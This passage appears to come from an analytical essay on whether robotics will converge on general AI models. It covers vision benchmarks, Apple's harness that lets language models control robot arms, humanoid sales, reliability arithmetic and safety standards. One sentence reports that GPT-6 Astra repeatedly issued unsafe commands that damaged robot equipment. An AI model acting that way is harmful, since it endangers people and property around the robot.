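JD, a Chinese online retailer, found a similar trend over a shorter range, from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours of human video. So more data still helps at every scale that companies have tried. But they haven't measured this trend across the full range of physical work, including tasks that depend on force and touch.

### One dataset or several?

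The argument for lasting specialisation assumes that each skill needs its own large dataset. Recordings of people weaken that assumption, because people use these skills together. Someone making a bed looks for the corner of the duvet, walks round to the other side and pulls it straight, so a single video shows all three skills.

Figure has used such recordings to train more than one skill. In *Project Go-Big*, one network controlled both navigation and manipulation, and it learned to navigate from human video alone. Helix 2.5 also learned vision from the Index dataset, without earlier training on web images. The same dataset prepared it for tasks involving towels, toys and beds, which combine vision, walking to the right place and handling both stiff and soft objects.

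Balance still needs its own data. The network in Project Go-Big output walking velocities, and another controller handled the individual joints. But simulated practice is easy to generate, so this is a much smaller obstacle than needing a separate 100,000 years of data for each skill.

Sharing a dataset doesn't prove that the skills help each other. Testing that would require, for instance, removing the walking from the recordings and checking whether the robot got worse at folding towels. Engineers still collect robot data for each job and each new body. At an hour per job, a household with a hundred chores would need a hundred hours of data, or a model that can learn each one from a single demonstration.

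## Can a general AI model see and act without specialist training?

If a general AI model could already do a hundred household chores, nobody would need to collect robot data for them. During 2026 several teams connected Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to robots, and on some tests these general models beat vision-language-action models (VLAs) and world-action models (WAMs). But a model has to see well before it can guide a robot arm, and as recently as 2025 general models were poor at the kind of vision robots need.

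### Seeing

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other general models with specialist vision models. The tests included detecting objects, outlining them and estimating how far away each part of a scene is. General models usually answer in text, so the researchers split each task into a series of smaller questions. None of the general models came close to the best specialists on any task. They were notably better at recognising things than at judging shape and distance, which a robot also needs to do to grasp objects.

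Image generators can also do vision tasks by drawing the result. At Google, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, mixed a small amount of vision data into the usual training of the image generator Nano Banana Pro. If a user asks the resulting model, Vision Banana, to colour a skateboard pure yellow, software can read the outline from the yellow pixels. To show depth, the model uses colours to represent distances. The same network does every task with only a change of prompt.

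Researchers usually score an outline by how much it overlaps the correct one:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of pixels the model marked and $B$ is the correct set. An outline that contains the whole object plus an equal area of background scores 50%. When the prompt described the object indirectly, Vision Banana scored 79.3% and the specialist model SAM 3 scored 77.0%, both in combination with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vision Banana also slightly outperformed Depth Anything 3, a specialist model for estimating distance.

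Vision Banana did less well against specialists that had trained on data from the same benchmark. On street scenes, it scored 69.9%, compared with 84.2% for the best of these specialists. In a test of detecting and outlining every object that matches a phrase, the specialist SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100. Vision Banana scored 47.5 with help from a small Gemini model, and Gemini 2.5 alone scored 13.0. By April 2026, a lightly tuned image generator could rival specialists, but a general model that answered in text could not.

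Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, left out the extra training and gave ordinary image generators nothing but a prompt. The table compares one of them, Nano Banana 2, with the best specialist in each test:

| Test | Nano Banana 2 | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining an object from a direct description | 70% overlap | 79% |
| Outlining an object from an indirect description | 70% overlap | 63% |
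| Outlining objects in paintings | 83% overlap | 76% |
| Outlining objects in manga | 55% overlap | 18% |
| Estimating depth indoors | 12.8% average error | 4.5% |
| Counting objects | wrong by 7.3 on average | wrong by 16.7 |

The generator did best on unusual images and on indirect descriptions, which required some reasoning to interpret. Its lead on indirect descriptions may not mean much, because the specialist, SAM 3, was paired with a fairly small language model. SAM 3 scored much higher in Google's test, where it was paired with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting was the only test that also included general models that answer in text, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest average error, at 4.4 objects.

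Specialist models are still better at estimating depth. At a distance of 2 metres, an error of 12.8% is about 26 centimetres, enough for a gripper to miss a cup. The test was also easier than real use, because the software first stretched and shifted each depth map to fit the true distances as closely as possible, and a robot in a kitchen doesn't have those distances. Specialist models are also much faster. Depth Anything V2 processed about 14 images a second, while Qwen-Edit, an image generator that Di and colleagues ran on the same type of chip, took 40 seconds per image.

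A robot, though, can carry a depth camera, or move an ordinary camera and take another picture, so it doesn't have to judge distance from a single photograph.

### How Apple's agent controls an arm

Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple gave general AI models direct control of robot arms in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026). Software called a harness connects the model to the robot and provides basic functions. The model writes a short Python program, for example to fetch a camera image, measure an object or move the arm. The harness runs the program and returns the output, and the model then writes the next one. The harness has no ready-made functions for grasping, pushing or placing.

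In one simulated episode, Claude Opus 5.5 put a banana in a bowl in eight turns. Its first program read the instruction and displayed two camera views, and its second fitted a box around the banana to find which way it was pointing. The model then planned a grasp across the banana's width and previewed the movement. A collision check showed the gripper would touch the table, so the model raised the grasp slightly before moving the arm. After an image from the wrist camera confirmed that the banana was between the fingers, the model closed the gripper and lifted the banana.

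The gripper's reading had changed after the lift, which suggested that the banana had slipped or turned. The model located the bowl again, estimated that the banana now hung 7 centimetres below the gripper, and carried it high enough to clear the rim before letting go.

Conventional software handles the motors. The model lists a series of waypoints, each with a position and angle for the gripper, an arrival time, and whether the fingers should be open or closed. Between two positions $p_0$ and $p_1$, the gripper follows

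$$p(t) = p_0 + \sigma(u)\,(p_1 - p_0), \qquad \sigma(u) = 10u^3 - 15u^4 + 6u^5$$

where $u$ rises from 0 to 1 over the movement. In a 20-centimetre movement, the gripper covers only 2 centimetres in the first quarter of the time and 10 by the halfway point, so it starts and stops gently. The harness then calculates the joint angles for every time step. It refuses the whole movement if any position is out of reach or any joint would have to turn too fast. Ken Goldberg recommended combining learned models with this kind of engineering, although here the learned model has no robot training from Apple at all.

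### What the agent achieved

RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated tasks for one robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. Without demonstrations or practice, Apple's agent succeeded in 85.6% of attempts when it used Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% when it used Opus 5.5. The best VLA on the public leaderboard succeeded in 49.2%, and the best WAM, FLUX 3 Action, in 42.9%. When the instructions were vague, the agent with Gemini 4 Argon still succeeded in 84.0% of attempts, but FLUX 3 Action fell to 28.4%.

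Bagherieh and colleagues examined all 173 of Gemini 4 Argon's failures and attributed 121 to the benchmark. In 44 of them, the automatic check rejected a result that satisfied the instruction. That is a reasonable complaint, though the same checks probably rejected some of the VLAs' and WAMs' successes too. In the other 77, the object was a poor match for the gripper, such as a pomegranate 11.5 centimetres wide when the fingers open to 8.5. These failures are harder to excuse, because a robot in a home will also encounter objects too wide for its gripper.

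The team then tried 12 tasks on real robot arms, with nine attempts at each. The agent used Opus 5.5. These are the results for five of the tasks and for all 12 together:

| Task | π0.5 (VLA) | FLUX 3 Action (WAM) | Apple's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Pack canned food into a bin | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Put away every tool except the hammer | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
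| Put an upside-down bowl on a plate | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Cover each cube with a cup, then uncover the yellow one | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| All 12 tasks | 30 of 108 | 49 of 108 | 104 of 108 |
| Average time when successful | 62 seconds | 44 seconds | 280 seconds |

The agent had one advantage over π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action. When a collision stopped the arm, the agent could clear the error and continue, whereas the attempt ended for the other two. Without this ability, the agent succeeded in 94 of 108 attempts, and its score for packing cans dropped from nine to three. It still had only about a quarter as many failures as FLUX 3 Action, compared with about a fifteenth when it could clear errors.

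The choice of tasks also favoured a general model. Several required the robot to remember something it could no longer see, exclude an object or work out an order, and the specialists did best on the simple task of putting two things in a bowl. RoboLab provides no training data for its tasks, so the VLAs and WAMs couldn't train on them either. A specialist trained on one job can be extremely reliable, as Generalist's GEN-1 was. Apple's results are strong evidence that general models handle unfamiliar tasks better, but they don't show which kind of model would do better at a job that a factory repeats for years.

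#### Solutions that nobody demonstrated

The agent's most interesting successes came when the obvious movement was impossible. In one real-world trial, an upside-down bowl on top of a bin was too wide to grip, so the agent slid a plate against the side of the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. In another, a mustard bottle stood 4 centimetres out of reach, and the agent used a wooden spoon to tip it towards the arm. The agent also lifted the pomegranate in some attempts, for example by pinning it against a heavier object and sliding the open gripper underneath.

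A VLA would probably need recordings of similar tricks to learn them, but the general model could work them out from what it had already learned about shapes, weight and contact. *Embo-Harness* (2026) supports this explanation with tests of GPT-6 Astra on 20 RoboLab tasks. Astra could generate some robot actions directly, but it performed much worse that way, which suggests that its skill doesn't come mainly from learned habits of robot movement.

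### The model and the harness

Apple tested 13 models in the same harness. On RoboLab-120, the agent succeeded in 35.2% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.5, 51.6% with the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and 82.8% with Opus 5.5. The lowest score for any model was 12.8%. Anthropic achieved the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 without having to collect robot data for each of these tasks, so roboticists benefited from work that was mostly aimed at other uses.

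Apple also tried adding routines that chose a grasp and carried out the whole pick-up or placement. These raised the weakest model's success rate by 17.6 percentage points but lowered the rates of the four strongest models by up to 7.5 points. The routines sometimes failed and retried without reporting what had gone wrong, whereas a strong model that controlled each movement itself could find the mistake and correct it.

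Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than any change to the harness. That holds for the changes they tested, but their comparison with Astranomy, a similar agent from NVIDIA, suggests that the harness can matter more. Astranomy succeeded in 74.8% of RoboLab-120 attempts with GPT-6 Astra. With Opus 5.5 on a set of 30 tasks, its success rate was 25.3%, while Apple's agent reached 84.7% with the same model on the same tasks. This 59-point gap is larger than the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 in Apple's harness.

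Astranomy has the model choose one small movement at a time and doesn't let it run code, while Apple's agent can plan a whole path and use programs to measure things. The difference also affects cost. An average attempt cost $1.39 with Apple's agent and Opus 5.5, compared with $36.40 for Astranomy with GPT-6 Astra.

Progress has been fast in both seeing and acting. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes tests in which language models controlled several kinds of robot, using anything from direct motor commands to much broader instructions. On one set of 40 simulated arm tasks, the models completed at most 5.5%. By November, Apple's agent succeeded in 95.2% of attempts on a modified version of that benchmark, compared with 34.9% for π0.5. The models, the harness and the exact tasks had all changed, so the rise from 5.5% to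 95.2% gives only a rough idea of how much the general models improved.

### Working without depth or calibration

The arms in these tests had depth cameras, and the software knew exactly where each camera was. Most VLAs use ordinary colour images, so the extra information might have explained the agent's lead. Apple removed it in stages:

| What the agent received | Success with Opus 5.5 | Model calls per attempt |
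|---|---|---|
| Images, depth, camera calibration and object-detection tools | 82.8% | 34.8 |
| The same without the tools | 81.9% | 38.7 |
| Images and calibration | 81.1% | 46.3 |
| Images only | 75.8% | 53.5 |
| Written descriptions instead of images | 36.8% | not reported |

With images alone, the agent still did much better than the best VLA. It managed this by working out the missing geometry. In one attempt it moved the wrist camera to several known positions, took a picture at each, and matched small details between the pictures. It then wrote a program to solve

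$$\min_{K,\,C,\,P_j} \sum_{i,j} \lVert x_{ij} - \text{proj}(K, C, T_i, P_j) \rVert^2$$

where $T_i$ is the known position and angle of the gripper in picture $i$ and $x_{ij}$ is where detail $j$ appears in it. The program looks for the lens settings $K$, the camera's placement on the gripper $C$ and the true location of each detail $P_j$ that together best predict all the pictures.

The model's first answer put the camera 2.8 metres above the gripper, which was absurd. The model traced the error to its pictures, which weren't enough to determine the camera's distance in that direction, so it took two more from tilted angles and solved the problem again. The attempt took 44 calls to the model, of which the first 16 were for calibration and measurement.

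Specialists in computer vision developed every step of this method. The general model still relied on their knowledge, but could apply it without a vision engineer on the team. Weaker models could not do this, and Haiku 5.5's success rate fell from 51.6% with all the information to 10.7% with images only.

### Learning from practice without retraining

RoboDojo is a harder benchmark, with 42 simulated tasks for two robot arms. Apple's agent, using Opus 5.5 and plain images, succeeded on 26.4% of first attempts. The team then gave it a folder for notes and code that it could keep between attempts. After up to 48 practice attempts per task, it succeeded 84.1% of the time on new arrangements of the objects, compared with 68.9% for the best entry on the leaderboard.

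A task based on mahjong shows what the agent gained from the folder. The robot had to take a tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row, but the instructions didn't say that the tile should be the right way up. The model compared the final images of a failed attempt and a successful one, found that the tile was upside down in the failed attempt, and recorded which end to hold. The success rate on new arrangements eventually rose from 10% to 100%.

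The 84.1% figure somewhat overstates the agent's typical performance, because Apple repeated the practice five times for each task and used the best run. In a stricter test, the agent tried each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and kept only lessons that might apply elsewhere. Its overall success rate rose to 57.6%. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last 12, which it hadn't yet attempted, had risen from 24% to 47%.

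This is transfer between handling tasks without any change to the model's parameters. Later lessons didn't wipe out earlier ones, since the agent could add a new note without overwriting an old one. The agent also became more specialised as it practised, because its folder filled with knowledge about one robot and one set of jobs. A different model could use the same knowledge. Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% after its own practice and 42.7% with the notes and code that Opus 5.5 had written.

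### Moving objects, fingers and balance

In Apple's successful real-world trials, the arm moved for an average of 69 seconds, and reasoning and image processing took the other 211 seconds. The agent took three minutes to put the cube and banana in the bowl, while π0.5 did it in 26 seconds. Bagherieh and colleagues accept that the agent isn't practical yet. They expect this to change, partly because the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling about tenfold a year, but lower prices won't necessarily make the agent faster.

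Speed is a more serious problem when something moves. The model can't revise a movement already under way, so it can't react if an object slips or a target changes direction. Most of Apple's test scenes stayed still unless the robot touched something, and the simulators paused while the model was reasoning. But one RoboDojo task has a conveyor belt that never stops, so the agent must aim at where the object will be.

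RoboDojo's developers had similar results when they tested GPT-6 Astra themselves. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 specialist policies then on the leaderboard. But it succeeded only 2% of the time at building a tower, where the best specialist managed 79%, and never at inserting tubes into a rack, where the best managed 59%. The team stopped its tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment. Apple's trials on real robots went much better with another model and a harness that checked each path, so this limit may not last.

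Controlling fingers and legs was harder still. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robot company Galbot, tested whether Astra could keep turning a cylinder held in a simulated robot hand. Astra kept the cylinder close to the target angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a specialist model trained by reinforcement learning. It never lost its grip on a rectangular block but turned it too slowly. To turn an object, some fingers have to let go and move while the others hold on, and Astra rarely coordinated this.

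For walking, Galbot had Astra plan a humanoid's movements. Each call had to produce 1,625 numbers describing half a second of motion for the body and 29 joints. A separate, pretrained controller then tried to follow the plan. On the fifth and best attempt, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds but ended 6.5 metres short of its goal. A specialist planner completed the same course in 13 seconds.

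Those 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each, so the simulator was paused for about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. Astra would have to be more than 300 times faster to keep up with a real robot in this set-up. A humanoid can fall in about a second. But the simulated robot didn't reach the goal even though Astra had all the time it needed, so a faster version of the same model might fail too.

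### Which specialist skills are still needed?

The general model did much better when specialist controllers handled the details of movement. With pretrained whole-body controllers keeping a simulated humanoid balanced, Astra succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts at tasks such as bending to pick something up and passing a carton from one hand to the other. In a test of following spoken-style directions through unfamiliar buildings, it reached the goal in 92% of attempts, compared with 72% for the best specialist navigation models. A general model can therefore choose where a robot walks before it can control the robot's steps.

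A specialist model helps a general one control a robot arm on some tasks but not others. Galbot let Astra accept or correct movements proposed by π0.5. This raised the success rate from 26% to 48% on ten RoboDojo tasks for which π0.5 had special training. On ten simpler RoboLab tasks, for which π0.5 had no such training, Astra succeeded 98% of the time alone and 92% with π0.5's help. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) reports that Astra also did better without a specialist on simulated tasks that require memory. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of attempts when it chose every movement of the gripper, but in 79.1% when it directed a policy trained for those tasks.

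For slow work with a simple gripper, a general model can replace much of the specialist training that roboticists thought necessary. This weakens the argument that every manipulation skill needs its own large dataset. It could also bring useful robots sooner, because a model running in the cloud could control many existing machines after a software update, as the MIT computer scientist Isola points out in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026). Isola adds that such robots still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

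Fast control still needs a separate controller, but a general model might help build it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Astra wrote a program to play a simulated piano with two robot hands, then improved it through practice. The program sent commands to 45 joints 20 times a second, far faster than Astra could have itself. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest using their agent's experience to create fast controllers or train smaller models. If this approach worked for balance, a humanoid would still need a separate controller for its legs, but engineers might no longer need a separate research field to produce it.

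## Do buyers reward single-purpose machines?

Factories and warehouses might keep buying single-purpose robots even if engineers no longer needed separate research fields to design them. The argument for lasting specialisation assumes that these buyers will, and that their demand will keep robot makers producing them. Most spending still goes to single-purpose robots, but humanoid sales are growing much faster.

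### What is in use

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted a record 5 million robots working in factories in 2025, 9% more than the year before (IFR, 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, of which the largest group, 117,000, was for transport and logistics. Most of Amazon's million-plus warehouse robots carry shelves and carts.

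Most industrial robots are arms that repeat one programmed movement, such as welding the same seam on every car. Yet the official definition, which the International Federation of Robotics uses, describes an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The arm could do many jobs, but it becomes a single-purpose machine when engineers fit a tool to it, build fixtures to hold the parts and write the program.

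Humanoids are harder to count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) and Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, give five different figures for the first half of 2026:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
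| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 by Chinese companies |
| Head of a Chinese national industry body | over 40,000 from China |

*China's humanoid robot makers explained* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) points out that many of these estimates rely on the companies' own reports, but shipments are clearly growing. IDC's increase of 432% implies that about 4,700 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2025, and Counterpoint's increase of nearly 300% implies about 5,500. *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports that Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September 2026. At that pace, manufacturers ship about one humanoid for every 12 industrial robots.

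Few of the new humanoids do factory work. According to Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026), most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in amusement parks, shops and similar places. One AgiBot humanoid performs a tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai. Other buyers include research laboratories, pharmacies and carmakers, and Liao describes the factory lines as trials. A theme park buys a robot partly for its looks, and visitors may not mind if it works slowly. Rising shipments are therefore weak evidence that employers want a general-purpose worker.

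### Why a buyer might want a specialist

BMW has been testing Figure's humanoids at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots take components out of containers, load them into a trolley and haul it away. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes Ulrich Wieland, a logistics executive at BMW, who said that such robots are "still slower than humans", though improving quickly. It also quotes Ben Armstrong of MIT, who called humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" because simpler automation can do many repetitive jobs for less.

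Humanoid robots may not be much more expensive than industrial robots. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations of industrial robots at $16.7 billion. Divided among the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024, that is about $31,000 each. AgiBot had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Even if all that revenue came from humanoids, the average would be about the same. Some of those humanoids may be too weak for an industrial arm's job, but the buyer of an arm has to pay extra for tools, fencing and programming.

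Speed matters to buyers because a robot that takes twice as long over each part has to cost less than half as much to be worth buying. A slow robot in the middle of a production line also delays every step after it.

A single-purpose machine is also easier to repair. When a programmed arm misses a part, a technician can check the sensor, the fixture and the line of code that sets the position. A large network has no such line to check, but general AI models may help find the fault. While developing Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to watch videos of failed attempts, suggest what had gone wrong, and then test fixes in simulation and on real robots. ifeng's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) describes the method but doesn't report how often the diagnoses were right.

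#### Certifying a robot that can fall over

Safety rules favour fixed machines with fixed jobs. Under ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, engineers assess the whole installation, including the tool and the part it holds. An arm that only places plastic caps needs one assessment. If it also handles knives or hot pans, each job adds new hazards to assess.

A more basic problem is that legged robots are harder to stop safely. Cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe, because brakes hold its joints still, but a balancing robot may fall over, as Brooks warned. In 2025 a group at ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that have to balance actively. Such a standard has to define a safe stop for these robots. It might, for instance, require the robot to crouch or sit before it cuts the power.

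AI control also makes robots harder to validate and oversee, according to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, accepts that safety becomes "even more pressing" as robots enter more kinds of situation. Her team's newer model adjusts the robot's movements as it works to keep it clear of hazards. By the company's figures, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. That is a real improvement, but the figures don't show how often the robot still hits someone, which a certifier needs to know.

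All this could delay general walking robots for years, but it probably won't stop them permanently, because a general robot can start with a few approved jobs in a restricted area and add others as evidence builds up.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid had worked on car production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Its job was kitting, or gathering the parts for each car in the order the line needs them. Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put each in the right place in a container. A Gemini reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

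The lines were in normal use, which makes the result more convincing than a laboratory demonstration. But the companies call the project a proof of concept, and ifeng's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The number of attempts strongly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 48 out of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 99%. With 960 out of 1,000, the range would be roughly 95% to 97%.

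Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model's performance, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. Mercedes-Benz was therefore testing a general model that engineers had narrowed to one job. Without such training, the same model is much less dependable. When Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, depending on the type of task. It picked up pastries with tongs every time, up from 5% for its predecessor, but it hung up a cardigan in only 62% of attempts and folded trousers in 40%, both up from zero.

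### What 96% means on a production line

If a robot handles $n$ parts an hour and succeeds with each one with probability $p$, the average number of failures per hour is

$$n(1-p)$$

If a machine handles 60 parts an hour, it fails 2.4 times an hour at a 96% success rate and about once every 17 hours at 99.9%. The last column below shows the chance of finishing a ten-step household task, $p^{10}$, if every step has the same success rate $p$ and one mistake ruins the task.

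| Success rate per part or step | Failures an hour at 60 parts an hour | Average time between failures | Chance of finishing ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.4 | 25 minutes | 66% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 99% |
| 99.99% | 0.006 | about a week of continuous work | 99.9% |

The effect of these failures depends on how much work each one interrupts. Suppose a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure. At a 96% success rate, each robot needs 4.8 minutes of the worker's time per hour, so one person can look after about 12 robots. At 99.9%, one person could in theory look after 500. If each failure instead stops the whole line for two minutes, a single robot at 96% reduces the plant's output by 8%, which no carmaker would accept.

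Homes can tolerate different failure rates, because a household robot might do ten chores a day instead of hundreds of picks an hour. If each chore took ten steps and the robot succeeded at each step 96% of the time, it would fail at three or four chores every day. At 99.9% per step, it would fail at about one chore every ten days. Many owners could accept that if the failure were a sock left on the floor and not a broken glass. Retrying failed steps would reduce these failure rates.

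High reliability also takes a long time to prove. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a buyer needs to see about 3,000 consecutive successes, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. At 60 attempts an hour, that takes 50 hours. Testing a general robot to the same standard on 50 different jobs would take 2,500 hours, unless success at some jobs were good evidence about the others. This gives specialised robots a lasting advantage, even over a general model that is just as good. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* lists humanoids' need to prove their reliability and efficiency among the year's main trends.

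### Why a buyer might want a general machine

A specialised machine is a good buy only if its one job keeps it busy. Suppose a small warehouse has five jobs that each take an hour and a half a day. Five specialised machines at $30,000 each would cost $150,000 and stand idle most of the time. One general robot working at the same speed could do all five jobs in seven and a half hours, and would be the better buy at any price below $150,000. Even at half the speed, it would finish in 15 hours. A factory that runs one job round the clock gains nothing from this flexibility, and a robot working at half the speed would do only half as much work there.

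GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies, may take up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years under an agreement with Apptronik. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) lists picking goods, moving cases and totes, packing and sorting among the tasks planned for trial. GXO would pay for the robots as a service, so it wouldn't have to buy machines that might soon be out of date.

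The agreement depends on trials that start in 2027. The two companies will assess each use separately against productivity and safety targets, and the rollout will go ahead only if the robots meet them. So GXO wants a machine that can change jobs, but it will judge that machine on each job separately, much as it would judge a single-purpose one.

A general-purpose robot has another advantage in buildings designed for people, since the owner doesn't have to rebuild the aisles. Car companies disagree about how much of the human body is worth copying. Sterling Anderson, GM's product chief, thinks hands are useful in factories but says "it's not clear that legs are". GM is trying robots that have arms and hands but don't walk, and Renault has introduced a robot without a head.

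Demand for single-purpose robots can lead to integrated ones if the single purpose is varied enough. A robot doing BMW's trolley job has to find the parts, grip them, walk and pull a load, so a buyer who wants only that job still needs a machine that combines vision, grasping and walking.

Robot makers have their own reason to prefer general-purpose systems. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would add $1 million to the cost of each robot in a fleet of 1,000, but only $1,000 each in a fleet of a million. No single warehouse job needs a million robots of the same new kind, so a company that spends that much has to sell the model for many jobs.

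### Will specialists lock the industry in?

Economists use "lock-in" for a market that stays with a product because it is already established. In robotics, the argument goes, makers of specialised machines use the income from sales to improve them, and so win more orders. General robots therefore never sell enough to become good, even if they would eventually have been better.

There is some evidence that buyers reward single-purpose machines. The industrial robot business has been selling robots for decades and has millions in use, but it hasn't produced a general robot. Amazon's fleet grew past a million robots while most of them still couldn't pick anything up. GM and Renault are now designing robots around the jobs they have, which could leave little demand for more general ones.

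But the lock-in is weaker than the number of installed robots suggests, because so many of them are general-purpose arms with narrow programs. If a general AI model can control an arm safely, a factory could keep the arm and replace the program, though it would often have to add cameras and repeat the safety assessment. Owners of machines without arms, such as shelf carriers, don't have this option.

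Production experience doesn't clearly favour the established product either. Manufacturers often find that costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. The stock of industrial robots is growing by 9% a year, so it takes about eight years to double, while humanoid makers are doubling their total output in months. If, for illustration, costs fell by 20% per doubling, four doublings would cut the cost of a humanoid by 59%. That is a factor of about 2.4, within the factor of four that Brooks thinks possible.

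#### Can specialist fleets pay for general robots?

Goldberg proposes the opposite, that specialised robots will provide the money and training data for general ones. Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters are a small example. Covariant, a Californian company that sold software for picking items in warehouses, went further and used the recordings to train a broader robot model, RFM-1, which it announced in 2024. Later that year Amazon, which already had a huge fleet of specialised robots, hired Covariant's founders and paid to license its more general models.

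If 1,000 humanoids at GXO each worked 16 hours a day for 300 days a year, they would record 4.8 million hours of data a year, about 100 times the rate at which Ambi was adding data. Unlike video of people, these recordings would include motor commands, but they would come from only a handful of warehouse jobs. GXO's customers also might not want a supplier to train on video from inside their buildings.

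Rather than wait for customers to provide training data, Apptronik opened a 90,000-square-foot "Robot Park" in Austin, Texas, in July 2026 to collect data for humanoids with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). Figure also collects training data, by paying people to film their chores. Working fleets may later become the main source of robot data, but companies are starting to train general models on data they pay for directly.

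Much of the early revenue from humanoids has come from laboratories, theme parks and shops, which neither prediction included. These customers are buying robots that aren't yet good enough for most factories, and their money pays for better motors and larger production runs. Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid, earned a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. AgiBot's revenue over six months was almost twice its revenue for the whole of 2025.

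That makes permanent lock-in less likely. Specialised robots would shut out general ones for good only if the companies building general robots ran out of money before their machines became useful. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that investors have become more cautious about China's humanoid makers. Demand for robot entertainers could also fade once the novelty wears off. But a profitable company like Unitree can keep improving its robots without new investment as long as those customers keep buying.

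## Did other separate fields merge, and how soon?

Even if the market may not keep robot skills separate permanently, research fields can stay separate for other reasons. Other groups of fields have merged to different degrees. General models took over most language tasks within a few years. Self-driving companies merged most of their software but kept some parts separate. Weather forecasting and protein folding still rely on specialised models.

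### Language

Language researchers used to need different data for each task, and each task had its own benchmarks. Translation systems learned from sentences paired with their translations, summarising systems from articles paired with summaries, and question-answering systems from passages with questions about them. Parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence, learned from sentences that linguists had analysed by hand (treebanks).

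Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 researchers about how natural language processing changed. In 2017 Google published the transformer, a network design that used almost no insights from linguistics. Google's BERT followed in October 2018 and broke records on many tasks. GPT-3, released in June 2020, no longer needed fine-tuning for each task. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the dissertation topics of his recent students, and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. The linguist Tom McCoy said that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made "entire types of research" uninteresting or impractical for academics.

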